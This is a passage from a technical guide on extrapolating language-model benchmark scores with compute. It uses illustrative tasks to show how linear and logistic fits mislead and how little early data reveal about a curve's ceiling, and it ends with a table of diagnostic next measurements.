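Suppose the forecaster had stopped at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, with scores of 25, 25.5 and 27. The slope is 1.0, with a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{2} = 1.1$, so there is no visible trend, as with Task A. The slope's interval is wider, from −1.1 to 3.1, because the range of compute is shorter. Extending the line to $10^{22}$ FLOPs gives a forecast of 29%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 36%. The real score is 79%. The forecast interval accounts for noise around a straight line, but not for the possibility that the curve bends.

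A logistic curve doesn't make the forecast reliable. With limits of 25% and 100%, a curve through the second and third scores predicts 49% at $10^{22}$ FLOPs. Moving the third score one standard deviation, from 27% to 25.5% or 28.5%, changes the forecast to 25.5% or 79%. The same sensitivity to small changes in the scores explains the failed forecast that van Adrichem and colleagues report, of nearly 100% for a Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%.

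The Task C curve, shifted right by a factor of 100 in compute, fits all five Task A scores to within 1.7 points. If Task A followed that shifted curve, it would reach 44% at $10^{23}$ FLOPs and 79% at $10^{24}$. A flat line at 25% fits the five scores about equally well.

Three kinds of further measurement could separate a task that stays flat from one that is about to climb:

- **More runs at the same scales.** If the logistic curve fitted to all five Task C scores is right, four runs at each of the first three scales would detect its slight early rise about five times in six. The extra runs would take $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. They could show that the score is rising, but not how high it will go.
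- **A more sensitive score.** The forecaster can rescore the existing models with the correct option's share of the probability or the proxy scores of Patel and colleagues, or give them hints. An improvement is a good reason to train a larger model, but it doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise.
- **One larger model.** At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, Task A scores 25% and Task C scores 44%. That gap is so large compared with the noise that a single run would nearly always reveal it.

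The rescoring needs no new training, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Task C with four models

The fourth score, 44%, makes the rise obvious, but it doesn't show where the curve will level off. The table shows two logistic curves that start at 25% and pass through the third and fourth scores. One levels off at 50% and the other at 100%.

| $x$ | Score | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
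| 0 | 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 27 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 44 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 3.5 | Not measured | 48.8 | 65.8 |
| 4 | Left out of the fit | 49.8 | 85.6 |

Both curves fit the four scores with an $R^2$ above 0.999, yet they predict 50% and 86% for the fifth model. Patel and colleagues' HellaSwag forecasts diverged in the same way, although every curve had an $R^2$ above 0.9 within the range used for fitting.

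Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data say so little about a ceiling. They discuss growth over time, but the mathematics is the same with $x$ in place of time. Let $y$ be the height above the floor and $L$ the height of the ceiling above the floor. A logistic curve then satisfies

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $k$ is the early growth rate. While $y$ is small compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. At the third score in Task C, where $y = 2$, the bracket is 0.92 for the lower ceiling and 0.97 for the higher one. A small difference in $k$ can hide that. At the fourth score, where $y = 19$, it is 0.24 for the lower ceiling and 0.75 for the higher one, so the curves separate quickly from there on.

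The problem is worse for some families of S-shaped curves. Sandberg and colleagues describe one in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so no one could tell them apart even with unlimited noise-free measurements. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a milder version for ordinary logistic growth. Data from the early and middle parts of the curve were enough to estimate the growth rate and starting value, but left an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling.

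Sandberg and colleagues also tried to recover a known ceiling of 1 from five noisy points on the lower part of a logistic curve. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers started by assuming that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so the estimate would have been exactly 1 even with no data. They also caution that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger.

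Fitting programs also tend to set the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends favoring the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and suggest treating them as a lower bound. In Task C, doubling the current height above chance would put the ceiling at 63% and predict a fifth score of 61%, which is 18 points below the actual score.

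Choosing the highest possible ceiling works better in this example, but the forecast of 86% is still 7 points too high. The error comes largely from the third score. If that score had been 28.5 instead of 27, the same ceiling would have given a forecast of 78%.

Because the whole rise depends on one run, the forecaster should first retrain the model at $10^{21}$ FLOPs with another seed. If the score is similar, a model at $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs would distinguish between the two ceilings, because their curves predict scores of 49% and 66% there. That gap is about 11 times the measured noise, and the run takes less than a third of the fifth model's compute.

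A stronger published model provides evidence that is easier to get but weaker. If it scores 90%, wrong labels cannot be holding every model to 50%. The forecaster's own training data could still be holding their models to that score, as when Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone and their scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

### From observation to next step

The table extends these diagnoses to the cases a forecaster is most likely to meet. Krajewski and colleagues recommend stating the compute threshold above which a forecast is meant to hold. For Task C, that threshold is somewhere above $10^{20}$ FLOPs, because up to that point its scores were indistinguishable from Task A's.

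| Observation | Likely shape | Cause to check first | Next measurement | Extrapolate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear slope, narrow interval (Task A) | Flat in the tested range | Models too weak, or wrong labels | A stronger published model, then a continuous score or hints | No; a later rise remains possible |
| No clear slope, wide interval (Task C, three models) | Undecided | Compute range too narrow | A continuous score, then one larger model | No |
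| Clear slope, scatter within the noise | Predictable | A bend hidden by the noise | A larger model left out of the fit | Yes, about as far as that test reached |
| Clear slope, scatter well above the noise (Task B) | Noisy | Differences in data, tuning or tokens per parameter | Loss for every model, then repeats where the score fell | Only as a wide range until the scatter is explained |
| Flat, then one high score (Task C, four models) | Start of a steep rise | One unusually lucky run | A second seed, then a model about three times larger | Only as a range covering the plausible ceilings |
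| Flat, then a climb that a logistic curve fits (Task C, five models) | Sigmoidal | A ceiling below 100% | A check of the labels, then a model nearer the plateau | One short step, with several ceilings |
| Falls, or falls and recovers | Inverse or nonmonotonic | Wrong labels, or an easier task that misleads the models | Separate scores for question groups chosen in advance, then a larger model | No |
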